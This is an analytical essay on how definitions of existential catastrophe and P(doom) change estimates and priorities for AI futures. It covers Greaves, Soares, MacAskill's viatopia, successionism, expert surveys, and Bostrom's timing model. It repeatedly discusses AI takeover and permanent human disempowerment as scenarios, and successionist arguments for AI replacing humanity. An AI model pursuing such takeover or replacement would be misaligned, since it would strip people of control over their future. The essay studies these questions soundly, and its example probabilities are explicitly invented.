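In 2013, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential catastrophe as either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord shortened this to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent, because extinction also destroys potential.

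Nobody goes extinct in C, so it can be a catastrophe only if it destroys potential. Suppose that AI takes everything except the Solar System, where people might live well for a very long time. A commenter on *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* points out that this falls well within Bostrom's definition, because people would miss out on nearly all of the 4 billion galaxies within reach.

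Another participant finds it absurd to put this in the same category as the violent death of everyone alive, since people would only be missing resources they never had or counted on. Most people would see it that way, which is a good reason not to use one word for both outcomes when talking to the public. But the objection doesn't show that the loss is small, because people can also lose something they never had, as a child who never learns to read does.

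Ord doesn't require a total loss for a catastrophe to count as existential. He leaves the threshold vague, but in a passage quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, he writes that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains." An event that halved the value of the future therefore wouldn't qualify, even though it might destroy far more value than all of human history has contained.

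### Whose potential, and compared with what

"Potential" might mean the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves tests this reading on a dictatorship that takes over the world and that people have only about a 1% chance of ever overthrowing. The best future is still possible, so by this reading the dictatorship destroys no potential. C would also destroy no potential if there were even a tiny chance that AI would one day give control back.

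She also rejects defining potential as how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible policy. Many catastrophes, including a permanent dictatorship, are catastrophes because people can't be expected to follow that policy. She concludes that potential should mean expected value, the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. If life under the dictatorship is worth very little, the dictatorship destroys nearly 99% of the future's expected value.

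On this reading, people could live through an existential catastrophe without knowing it. Suppose they discover, 50 years into AI rule, that they can never remove the AI. Greaves discusses a similar case and prefers to treat the discovery as only evidence of a catastrophe. The catastrophe happened earlier, when the AI became impossible to remove.

Greaves measures the loss against what people could previously expect, so whether C is a catastrophe depends on that expectation. Suppose the best future scores 100, extinction 0 and C 5, and an event counts as a catastrophe if it destroys at least 80% of the expected score. C is a catastrophe if people could otherwise have expected 30, because it destroys 83% of that, but not if they could have expected only 8, because it destroys 38%. So someone who thinks people would govern themselves badly may see C as a moderate loss, even if they agree it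 is worth only a twentieth of the best future.

It also matters whose potential is at stake. According to *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, Ord defines existential risk in terms of humanity because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. But if people create new kinds of moral agents, he counts them as part of "humanity". Greaves likewise thinks that replacing *Homo sapiens* with AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the AI is intelligent and sentient. She still thinks the extinction of life from Earth would be just as much of a catastrophe if happy aliens with no connection to us lived on a distant planet.

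Whether C is a catastrophe therefore depends on what the AI does with the other galaxies. If it leaves them empty, or fills them with machines that feel nothing, C is close to a total loss. If it fills them with minds that live wonderful lives, C could be one of the best futures available, whether or not people on Earth have any say in it.

### Nate Soares's scale from utopia to dystopia

Three years before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, Nate Soares proposed a scale for comparing whole futures, which he had worked out with Rob Bensinger. It has seven categories:

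| Category | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value |
| Weak utopia | Less than 95%, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with splendid human civilizations |
| Pretty good | Worse, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious meh | Worse than "pretty good" but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
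| Unconscious meh | In the same range, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

Even "pretty good" on this scale requires the equivalent of a universe full of fairly happy people. If AI did nothing worthwhile beyond Earth, C would therefore be only "meh", and so would D, as long as its poor people had lives worth living. The difference between C and D would matter enormously to the people living in them, but it is too small to change the rating.

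Soares then guessed how likely each category was in several scenarios, though he called his 2022 numbers rough and unstable. For a scenario in which humanity somehow never builds superintelligence, his odds were about 3% for strong utopia, 15% for weak utopia, 21% for "pretty good", 15% for "conscious meh", 42% for "unconscious meh" and 3% for weak dystopia.

Most of the pessimism in those figures comes from the threat of aliens. Soares thought that without superintelligence, humanity had an 80% chance of eventually losing its part of the universe to an alien species or to AI that aliens had built. His odds imply a 14% chance of strong utopia and a 68% chance of weak utopia if nobody interfered. He expected far better results from superintelligence that people had successfully aimed at what they ideally want. He was highly confident that misaligned superintelligence would lead to "unconscious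 meh". So someone can warn that AI will probably kill everyone and also think that giving up superintelligence forever would be a terrible mistake.

One commenter questioned Bensinger's confidence about misaligned AI, guessing a 60% chance of "unconscious meh", 10% of "conscious meh" and 30% of weak dystopia. The commenter argued that because developers train AI to predict what people say and do, its goals might involve people without being good for them, and an AI that pursued such goals to the limit could fill the universe with suffering. Bensinger replied that a functioning conscious mind is a very complicated target. Far more arrangements of matter have something to do with predicting people than are conscious, so he would still be surprised if the result resembled anything people care about, good or bad.

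Others disputed the questions. One reader objected that asking how well things would go with aligned superintelligence amounts to asking how likely a machine that creates good outcomes is to create a good outcome. Bensinger more or less agreed, but thought the answers would be a useful baseline. Another reader stopped partway through because they couldn't tell whose values the scale used. Bensinger told them to use their own, and recommended Yudkowsky's idea of *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. He expected much the same answer whether the extrapolation started from his own brain or from everyone's. If he is wrong, two people could agree on exactly what will happen and still put it in different categories.

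### MacAskill's case that survival isn't enough

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, splits the value of the future into two factors:

expected value = chance of surviving × value of the future if we survive

"Surviving" here means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. MacAskill's examples of such a loss include permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so humanity might not have "survived" in C even if ten billion people were alive. He measures the second factor, "flourishing", as a percentage of the best feasible future, meaning the future people would get if things went better than in 99.99% of the ways they might go.

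In his main example, which he describes as close to his own views, the chance of surviving is 80% and a surviving future is worth 10% of the best one, so the expected value is 8%. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Improving surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% of the best one would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

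The first two rows below use MacAskill's numbers, and the last two show what happens if survival is much less likely:

| Chance of surviving | Value if we survive | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points |
| 10% | 10% | 9 points | 9 points |
| 10% | 50% | 45 points | 5 points |

People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone could accept the formula and still think survival matters more. The gains also don't show what anyone can achieve in practice. Improving the long-run future may be much harder than preventing a disaster, which MacAskill considers the strongest argument against his view. He concludes only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

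Another reason he gives flourishing more weight is that a world that barely avoids extinction probably coordinates badly or is easy to disrupt, so it is also less likely than average to have a great future.

The argument depends most on the low value MacAskill gives to surviving futures. He and Fin Moorhouse define a near-best future as one with at least 90% of the value of the best, and compare reaching one to sailing to an uninhabited island. A crew might find the island because it is large and close, or because they navigate well. They might also send out small boats, so that only some of them need to find it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the island is small and that people are unlikely to steer towards it.

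The target might be small partly because value could work like a product of several factors. Suppose a future's value depends on ten things, such as how society treats animals and digital minds, how it uses distant galaxies, and what kinds of lives it creates. If the future scores 80% on each and the scores multiply, its total is only 11%. A society could be excellent for all its citizens and still lose most of its possible value by mistreating digital minds that outnumbered them a thousand to one. Nobody knows whether multiplying or averaging the scores is closer to the truth, but if they should be averaged, the same future gets 80%, and a near-best future is much easier to reach.

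Another reason is how value scales with resources. If value keeps growing in proportion to resources, a civilization that perfectly uses 1% of the reachable galaxies gets at most 1% of the possible value. If value levels off once there are enough good lives, a civilization might get nearly all the possible value from a single galaxy, or even from Earth. C is a disaster on the first view and could be close to ideal on the second, at least if control doesn't matter for its own sake.

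Steering toward a good future would require people to agree on what is valuable, or at least to care about finding out. If they disagreed, trade could help. Someone who wants only a comfortable life on Earth could exchange any claim to distant galaxies for something nearby, leaving the galaxies to people with more ambitious moral aims. But bargaining is also risky, because someone could threaten to create things that others find horrible in order to win concessions from them.

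### When nearly every outcome is a loss

By this standard, almost every future counts as a loss. MacAskill himself says that a future could be wonderful compared with today and still fall far short of what is possible. He suspects that the step from today's world to an ordinary person's idea of utopia may be very small compared with the step from that utopia to the best feasible future. If winning required even half the value of the best future, a world without poverty, disease or war that lasted a million years could count as a loss.

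*P(utopia) is more important than P(doom)* prompted a similar argument. It calculates that AI serving normal human values would contribute almost nothing to the expected value of the future compared with utopia. A commenter replied that a superintelligence aligned with normal human values "seems like a big win to me!" The calculation doesn't refute the commenter, because an outcome can be a big win and still be vastly worse than utopia.

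If this standard were the sole guide to action, it could justify an alarming risk of extinction. Suppose C is worth 0.1% of the best feasible future. Then a guarantee of C is worth a tenth as much as a gamble with a 1% chance of the best future and a 99% chance of extinction. Anyone who cared only about expected long-run value should take the gamble, even though it would almost certainly kill ten billion people who would otherwise have lived very well.

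MacAskill doesn't ask anyone to reason like this. He writes that his argument doesn't require maximizing the good by whatever means, and that people also have special obligations to those alive now. He also isn't trying to define winning and losing. The percentage is useful for comparing priorities, since it shows how much might be missing from a future that seems fine. But it is a poor test of whether humanity has lost, because it depends on what the best future would be, and MacAskill insists that people know almost nothing about that.

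### Winning as a good position

If nobody knows what the best future looks like, it may make more sense to define winning as being in a good position to find out. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill calls such a position "viatopia", a society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what career they want can still see that a good education will help.

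MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which aims at a particular ideal society. Past utopias, starting with Plato's, often look horrifying to later readers, and he expects that any utopia designed today would too. He also contrasts it with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering". That approach has a better record, but MacAskill doubts it will be enough when superintelligence creates many huge problems at once. For example, it doesn't help decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser first.

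MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. People should also be able to reflect on their values, better arguments should tend to win, and many different futures should stay possible. The "long reflection", an earlier proposal by MacAskill and Ord, is one version of viatopia, in which humanity first makes itself safe and then takes time to work out what a good future would be. MacAskill now thinks this might not take very long with help from superintelligence.

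Under the exact definition of viatopia, a society qualifies if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A society with a 50% chance of the best future and a 50% chance of immediate extinction would just qualify. The definition therefore needs a separate safety requirement, which the list supplies.

Ord's idea of *existential security* is such a requirement. *What is existential security?* quotes his description of it as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". The risk must either keep falling or be extremely low and roughly stable, but it doesn't have to be zero. If humanity faced a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe every year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years but less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting 100,000 years. If the risk were instead 1% in the first century and halved every century after that, humanity would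 have a 98% chance of avoiding catastrophe forever.

Security alone isn't enough either, because a society can be very safe and still have a poor future. An AI that ruled C could protect people from asteroids, plagues and one another for a billion years. But if it also prevented them from ever changing course, an existential catastrophe would already have happened by Ord's definition, and little of the future's value would be left to protect.

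F looks like the best candidate for a viatopia, but only if the people who govern it are willing to question their own values. F would fail if they spent their resources on rivalry or settled permanently on a mistaken ideal. C could conceivably qualify too, because Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that a society run by AI might reach a near-best future if the AI converged on the right moral view and acted on it. Viatopia is about where a society is heading, so it doesn't guarantee that people will be in control.

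The main attraction of this definition of winning is that people with different ideals can support it. A reader of the essay doubted even this, arguing that if "we" were capable of a productive discussion about where to go, we would already have had it. That is a serious problem for anything like a worldwide deliberation, but parts of the list need less agreement. For example, governments that disagree about the good life can still cooperate to prevent a war. Another reader wondered whether a viatopia should ever end, since a society that settled on a grand vision might be making a mistake it could no longer see. But never settling is a problem too, because some choices, such as whether to create a trillion new minds, are hard to reverse.

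### Whether AI successors could make A a win

In A, AI outlives humanity, so long-run value could in principle still be very high. Successionists could therefore call A a win, provided the AI was a worthy successor.

Some people who build AI have long held this view. In the 1980s and 1990s, the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children" and thought people should give them every advantage and then bow out. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error, has argued since 2023 that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and not fear it. According to Musk, Google's co-founder Larry Page once called him a "speciesist" for wanting to protect humans from being replaced by machines. Robin Hanson similarly views AIs as our descendants.

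In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller gave one of the more careful arguments that people should arrange their own extinction and leave the planet to artificial beings. He argues that people have a strong moral reason to make the world much better for future generations if this requires only a fairly small sacrifice on their part. They may soon be able to create artificial beings with better lives than humans can have, and the resources humans use would then do more good if these beings had them.

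Greaves's reasoning gives the idea some support. She thinks human extinction would be worse than the extinction of other species because humans have a high capacity for well-being and are the only species with a realistic chance of settling other parts of the universe. AI could have both properties. She adds that even AI that felt nothing might avoid a catastrophe by creating many other beings who lived well.

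The value of the future then depends on whether the successors, or anyone they create, can feel. Bostrom has compared a technologically advanced civilization without consciousness to a Disneyland with no children. Soares doesn't object to successors as such. He believes machines can be people, and hopes that humanity will one day build, befriend and perhaps become very different kinds of minds. But he thinks human consciousness resulted from accidents of evolution that training AI probably won't repeat. In 2022 he gave about a 90% chance that fewer than 1% of hundreds of random superintelligent systems would be conscious. That estimate rests on a theory of consciousness he hasn't fully set out, and others expect consciousness to arise much more easily.

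A conscious AI civilization could still be bad, because it could be full of suffering. MacAskill tentatively estimates that suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as an equal amount of happiness. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the successors would be happy and a 20% chance that they would suffer just as intensely. If suffering counts four times as much, the two possibilities cancel out, and A has the same expected value as an empty universe. If it counts ten times as much, A is much worse than an empty universe.

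Torres's three positions on the ethics of extinction, described earlier in the discussion of E, give different verdicts on A. On an equivalence view, only the process of going extinct can be bad, so the verdict depends on how the people in A died, whether or not they have successors. On a further-loss view, successors can help if the loss lies in missing happiness, art or science, since AI might produce all of these. They can't help much if the loss is of particular human things, such as friendships and family celebrations. Pro-extinctionists have the least reason to welcome A, although some people associate them with successionism. Someone who wants humanity to end because life involves too much suffering has no reason to prefer a future in which trillions of conscious machines suffer instead.

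The most common reply to successionism is that the people alive now would die or be displaced without having agreed to it. Shiller's argument assumes that the harm to existing people is fairly small. That could be true if they lived out their lives and had no children, but not if AI killed them. Killing more than eight billion people would be a monstrous crime even if the killers went on to have delightful lives. A measure based only on the value of the whole future can miss this, because it counts outcomes and not the actions that led to them.

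Consent is hard to obtain even for a gentle version of replacement, because humans would continue if a single community kept having children. A policy of replacing people only if they agree would almost certainly lead to a world with both humans and AI. To get from there to A, somebody would have to stop the remaining people from having children or wait for everyone to agree, which is very unlikely.

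A successionist who cares about long-run value also has little reason to want humans to disappear. If AI successors left the whole Milky Way to humans, they would still have almost all the reachable galaxies. If AI successors would have the best lives in the universe, that is a reason to create them, but it hardly supports a future without people.

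## How the choice of definition changes the estimated risk

People often quote their P(doom), their probability that AI leads to disaster, without saying what they would count as a disaster. Two people could agree on how likely each outcome is and still give very different figures if one counts a comfortable life under AI rule as a disaster and the other doesn't.

### One set of beliefs, five estimates

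Suppose someone gives A (everyone dead) a probability of 10%, B (the reserve) 3%, C (rich but powerless) 40%, D (mass poverty) 7%, E (a happy last generation) 5%, F (people govern) 20% and G (uploads and enhanced beings) 15%. These numbers are invented for the example.

| What counts as losing | Futures that count | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is dead, as in A | A | 10% |
| No meaningful population of the human lineage | A, B, E | 18% |
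| Mass death, or worse lives than today | A, B, D | 20% |
| No meaningful population of *Homo sapiens* | A, B, E, G | 33% |
| People lose control | A, B, C, D, E | 65% |

The same person could honestly report a P(doom) of 10% or 65%, depending on the definition. The 18% and 20% estimates are close, but only 13 percentage points of each cover the same outcomes, so people who quote similar figures may be worried about different things.

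Some of the entries are debatable. The third row assumes that B began with mass death, and the last row includes E because in the end nobody is left to decide anything. Someone who thinks that people in E used their control by choosing to have no children would get 60% instead of 65%.

Long-run value has no row because the verdict would depend on what happens in the rest of the universe, which the descriptions leave out.

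C accounts for 40 of the 55 percentage points between the lowest and highest estimates. The choice of definition therefore matters most to people who expect humanity to survive without power. Somebody who gave A a probability of 90% would estimate the risk at between 90% and 100% under every definition in the table, and could reasonably consider the discussion of definitions a distraction.

### What people count as doom

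In a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, users could pick the mildest outcome they would still call doom. The options ranged from catastrophic suffering to a world in which every group is much better off but inequality has grown. In one intermediate option, AI keeps about a thousand people alive in a space station forever. In another, it freezes everyone while its expansion overheats the Earth, and thaws them once the planet has recovered. In a third, milder one, AI takes control without bloodshed and stops people from settling space, but human welfare rises rapidly.

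About 80% of the 21 respondents didn't consider disempowerment to be doom, so most of them would presumably leave C out. A sample of 21 volunteers from one forum is very weak evidence of how people in general use the word, but these respondents follow the subject closely, and even they disagreed.

Poll respondents also gave probabilities. The median was 15% for a catastrophe with mass loss of life and 15% for disempowerment without one. Including disempowerment would roughly double the median respondent's P(doom), though adding medians is crude and some of the questions had only five to seven answers. One respondent thought disempowerment without mass deaths was 60% likely and a catastrophe much less likely, so for that person doom is probable or improbable depending on the definition.

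Another participant argued that the scenarios in the middle of the scale are unstable because people who are powerless, worthless and in the way "just end up dead". If that is right, B and C are only stages on the way to A. This is a prediction, though, so we still have to decide what to call a world in which people do survive.

In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who work on such risks, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Their comments suggest they interpreted the question differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't call it disempowerment if people's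 considered preferences still had a major influence, even if no present-day humans were around. A third wondered how much control most people have over their time today.

### What the expert surveys measured

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a much larger survey of 2,778 AI researchers, run by the research group AI Impacts in 2023. The survey asked most of them how likely an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was, giving human extinction as an example. It also asked participants one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

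| What the question covered | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, caused by people's inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| An "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

None of these questions separates extinction from disempowerment. A researcher who answered 5% might have meant 5% for extinction and 0% for disempowerment, or the reverse. It's also unclear whether C is "severe" enough to count.

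The differences between the rows are hard to interpret as differences in belief. Loss of control is only one way for AI to cause such an outcome, so the outcome in the third row can't be more likely than the one in the first, yet its median estimate is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, and many answers were near the border between 5% and 10%, so the gap could be due to chance. The "extremely bad" question sounds broader than the others but has the lowest mean, possibly because respondents had to divide 100% among several kinds of outcome, good and bad.

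Wording can have a far larger effect than this. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), who ran the survey, cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events. A factor of a million is the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million. AI researchers are probably less swayed by wording, but their median estimates are still imprecise.

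The best comparison for extinction alone is the forecasting tournament that defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Grace and colleagues report that the median AI expert there gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of prediction) gave 0.38%. The experts' 3% is below the 5% for extinction or disempowerment, as one would expect for a narrower outcome, but the two estimates come from different groups and have different deadlines.

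In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups of forecasters, one worried about AI and one skeptical, about more than one outcome. The main question was about existential catastrophe before 2100, meaning extinction or unrecoverable collapse, and the skeptics' median was 0.12%. Their median was about eight times as high, at 1%, for more than 60% of humans dying within a five-year period. The worried group's median for that outcome was 32%, so the two groups still disagreed widely.

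The institute also asked when AI would displace humans, defining displacement broadly enough to include people willingly deferring to AI advisers. The median years were 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the skeptics. At least half of the skeptics therefore expected some form of displacement eventually, although they thought catastrophe this century was very unlikely.

One commenter said the study's definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes they expected from AI takeover. AI could kill billions of people and take nearly everything while the economy kept growing and the population stayed above a million, which would meet neither of the study's thresholds for collapse. One of the researchers replied that they had wanted a better question about takeover but had struggled to write one that forecasters could score.

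Newer surveys haven't solved the problem. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a 2024 round of its survey, with results still to come. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the question in the first row of the table and reports a mean answer of 50.5% among people about to attend an event at Harvard. That figure isn't comparable with the researchers' 16.2%, because the respondents had chosen to come to a talk about AI risk and the new wording asked about AI progress that continued "unimpeded". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts, but on a different subject, namely which risks most concerned them over the five years to 2030.

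In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models the question in the first row. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among the human researchers. The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because they were trained on similar text, including earlier surveys. It also doesn't show how the definition changes the estimate, because each answer is a single probability covering both extinction and disempowerment.

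Differences in definition explain only part of the disagreement about the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Two experts could use the same definition and still estimate the risk differently because only one had heard the main arguments.

### Personal estimates and what they refer to

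Lists of famous people's P(doom) add to the confusion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives figures from below 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It warns that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. Yet it introduces the list with the 14.4% figure from the AI Impacts survey and calls that figure "extinction risk", although the survey question also included disempowerment.

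The list gives 20% for Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and 10–25% for Dario Amodei of Anthropic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes both statements: Bengio's 20% was for AI turning out "catastrophic", and Amodei's range was for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". A war that killed a billion people would fit both descriptions without coming close to extinction.

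In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues present some of the same figures as estimates of the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence, though they note that Amodei's also covers intentional misuse. They use the name "extinction doctrine" for the view that people will lose control of superintelligence and then die out or be permanently disempowered. They acknowledge that this includes futures in which humans survive, and defend the name by saying that the outcomes are similarly grave and irreversible. That is a reasonable moral position, but anyone who thinks C is acceptable will reject it, and the name makes it easy to overlook that grouping these outcomes together is a choice.

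A list of risk estimates can leave out what each number measures. The 46% from Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, was his estimate in a 2023 post of the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post, he gave a 20% chance that most humans would die in that period and a 22% chance of an AI takeover.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, recently put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with an estimate that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing extinction and would kill about half of all people on average. Multiplying 35% by 25% gives about a 9% chance of extinction through such a takeover.

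The estimated risk can depend as much on which causes a definition counts as on which outcomes it counts. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum gives a P(doom) of 2.6%, defined as the probability that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. The same writer gives about 8% to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Counting both would make the estimate about four times as high.

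David Duvenaud's figure depends even more on values. He told Wiblin that he put doom by 2100 at 70–80%. Shapira's *Top AI Professor Has 85% P(Doom)* gives a higher figure from another interview. By doom, Duvenaud means a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed. People might not literally be dead, but they might, for example, have been forced to become poor-quality uploads that nobody ever runs.

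Wiblin asked Duvenaud what his P(doom) would be if he thought a dynamic future full of other intelligent beings was good, even if he didn't find what they did beautiful. Duvenaud said only 5–10%. He would still worry about a single stable power that got its values wrong, but he would no longer count being replaced by more competitive beings as doom. His forecast was the same in both answers, so about 65 percentage points of his P(doom) come from his judgment that a future without people like him and his family is terrible, even if its inhabitants are having a wonderful time.

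### When an argument about extinction becomes one about disempowerment

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Levels of Doom* that disempowerment causes confusion because it falls between extinction and a very good future. Some people hear "disempowerment" and assume everyone dies. Others already feel powerless and are fine, so they assume it would be much like a good future.

Suppose Alice argues that superintelligence will kill everyone, and Bob replies that AI would probably care just enough to spare humanity. If Bob is right, he has answered her argument about extinction, but most of her reasons for thinking people would lose control remain. AI that spares people could still put them in B or C. In the invented example, if Bob showed that half the probability of A belonged to C, the chance of everyone dying would fall from 10% to 5%, but the chance of losing control would stay at 65%.

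Alice can make the opposite mistake. She might argue that an existential catastrophe is likely, which is easier to defend because the term includes disempowerment, and then talk as if she had shown that everyone will probably die. Nesov also describes a successionist who wants superintelligence for its own sake but talks about abundance and stability. Pointing out the risk of extinction won't persuade this person, who thinks extinction is unlikely and cares about something else.

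Nesov thinks it is useful to keep the campaign against AI killing everyone separate from the broader argument, because people who disagree about disempowerment can still agree that extinction is bad. The drawback is that someone who joins such a campaign may lose interest once extinction looks unlikely, even if C looks almost certain. One LessWrong commenter who favored keeping the two apart gave a 90% chance of disempowerment and a 30% chance of extinction if AGI arrived within a few years. The commenter thought the case for shutting down AI development would still hold if "extinction" became "extinction or disempowerment", but this is true only for people who think disempowerment is bad enough to justify a shutdown.

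### What each definition would have people do

The invented probabilities can also show how a definition changes priorities. Suppose that AI safety work moved half of A's probability to C, because AI became kind enough to keep people alive and well but still ruled them. Suppose that redistribution moved all of D's probability to C, and that sharing power more widely moved a quarter of C's probability to F. These effects are also invented.

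| Policy | Chance of A | No meaningful population of the human lineage | Mass death or worse lives | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 10% | 18% | 20% | 65% |
| AI safety work | 5% | 13% | 15% | 65% |
| Redistribution | 10% | 18% | 13% | 65% |
| Sharing power | 10% | 18% | 20% | 55% |

Redistribution is the best of the three policies for someone who cares about quality of life, but it's useless for someone who cares only about extinction or control. Sharing power reduces the largest estimate in the table but has no effect under the other definitions. Real policies would have side effects. Better safety work, for example, might also help people keep control. Even so, two people who agree on what every policy would do could want to fund different ones.

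Redistribution could even make control harder to keep. Duvenaud likes the idea of guaranteeing people a share of what AI produces. But he told Wiblin that if everyone lived on a fixed pool of government payments, people would be like baby birds competing for food. The government would have to decide whose way of life deserved support, and each group would have reason to want the others to have less influence. He acknowledged that people could also persuade the government to enlarge the pool, which would help everyone.

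Duvenaud thinks the usual research on loss of control is still massively underfunded, and that work on institutions is more neglected relative to its importance but much harder to make progress on. At the February summit, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, while respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on misaligned AI takeover. One attendee pointed out that the organizers had circulated widely read memos arguing for more work on preventing power seizures, which may partly explain the result. Concern about concentrated power extends beyond that group. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 23.5% of the experts put it among their top three worries, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

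Definitions of losing conflict most directly over the pace of AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats extinction as the outcome to avoid and concludes that all the relevant companies and governments have to stop racing. Amadori and colleagues describe a rival "dominance doctrine", which holds that whoever builds superintelligence first will control it and gain an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. Someone who accepts that doctrine and defines losing as being ruled by a rival country would expect their own country to lose if it slowed down and its rivals did not.

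### Timing superintelligence for people alive today

Judging outcomes by the interests of people now alive can lead to a surprising tolerance for risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) starts from the fact that about 170,000 people die every day. Everyone now alive will die without some great medical advance, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

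His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, it cures aging and everyone faces the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. With *x* as the chance of that, launching now increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on how much superintelligence is assumed to extend life. If it added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 33%.

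The choice isn't really between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety improves. Waiting a year kills about 2.5% of people through ordinary causes. If the risk is 10% and research reduces it by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by only one percentage point, which isn't worth it on this measure. His equations imply that people should launch when the risk has fallen to

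(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is today's annual death rate (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. For three speeds of progress, this gives:

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 10% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
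| 10% | 19% | None | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.6 years | 3.9 years |

The wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, because waiting is pointless if safety barely improves and needn't take long if it improves very fast. Bostrom then accounts for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives and their tendency to care less about the distant future. These considerations often lengthen the wait, though the prospect of a much better life after superintelligence can shorten it again.

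He also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system. In many of his scenarios, the best course is therefore to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving their interests extra weight favors a shorter wait.

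Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to secret or military projects, computers might keep improving so that progress is explosive when the pause ends, or governments might build an enforcement system that they later use to oppress people. The last risk gives someone who defines losing as loss of control a reason to worry about a global ban, even one that prevents extinction. But a company or government that is ahead could pause briefly on its own without creating such a system.

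These results all depend on how doom is defined. Bostrom's P(doom) is the probability that AI causes human extinction, or more generally the share of people it is expected to kill. He says the tolerable chance of *misaligned* superintelligence could exceed 97%, and perhaps reach 100%, because people might survive it. If AI in C let people live for 1,400 years, C would count as a triumph on this measure. The person in the invented example could believe there was a 65% chance of losing control forever and still favor launching immediately.

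Counting future generations reverses the conclusion. If civilization could last a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose one part in 100 million of that time, so the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by even that much. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be justified on this impersonal view if they made extinction less likely. He deliberately leaves that view out of the new paper.

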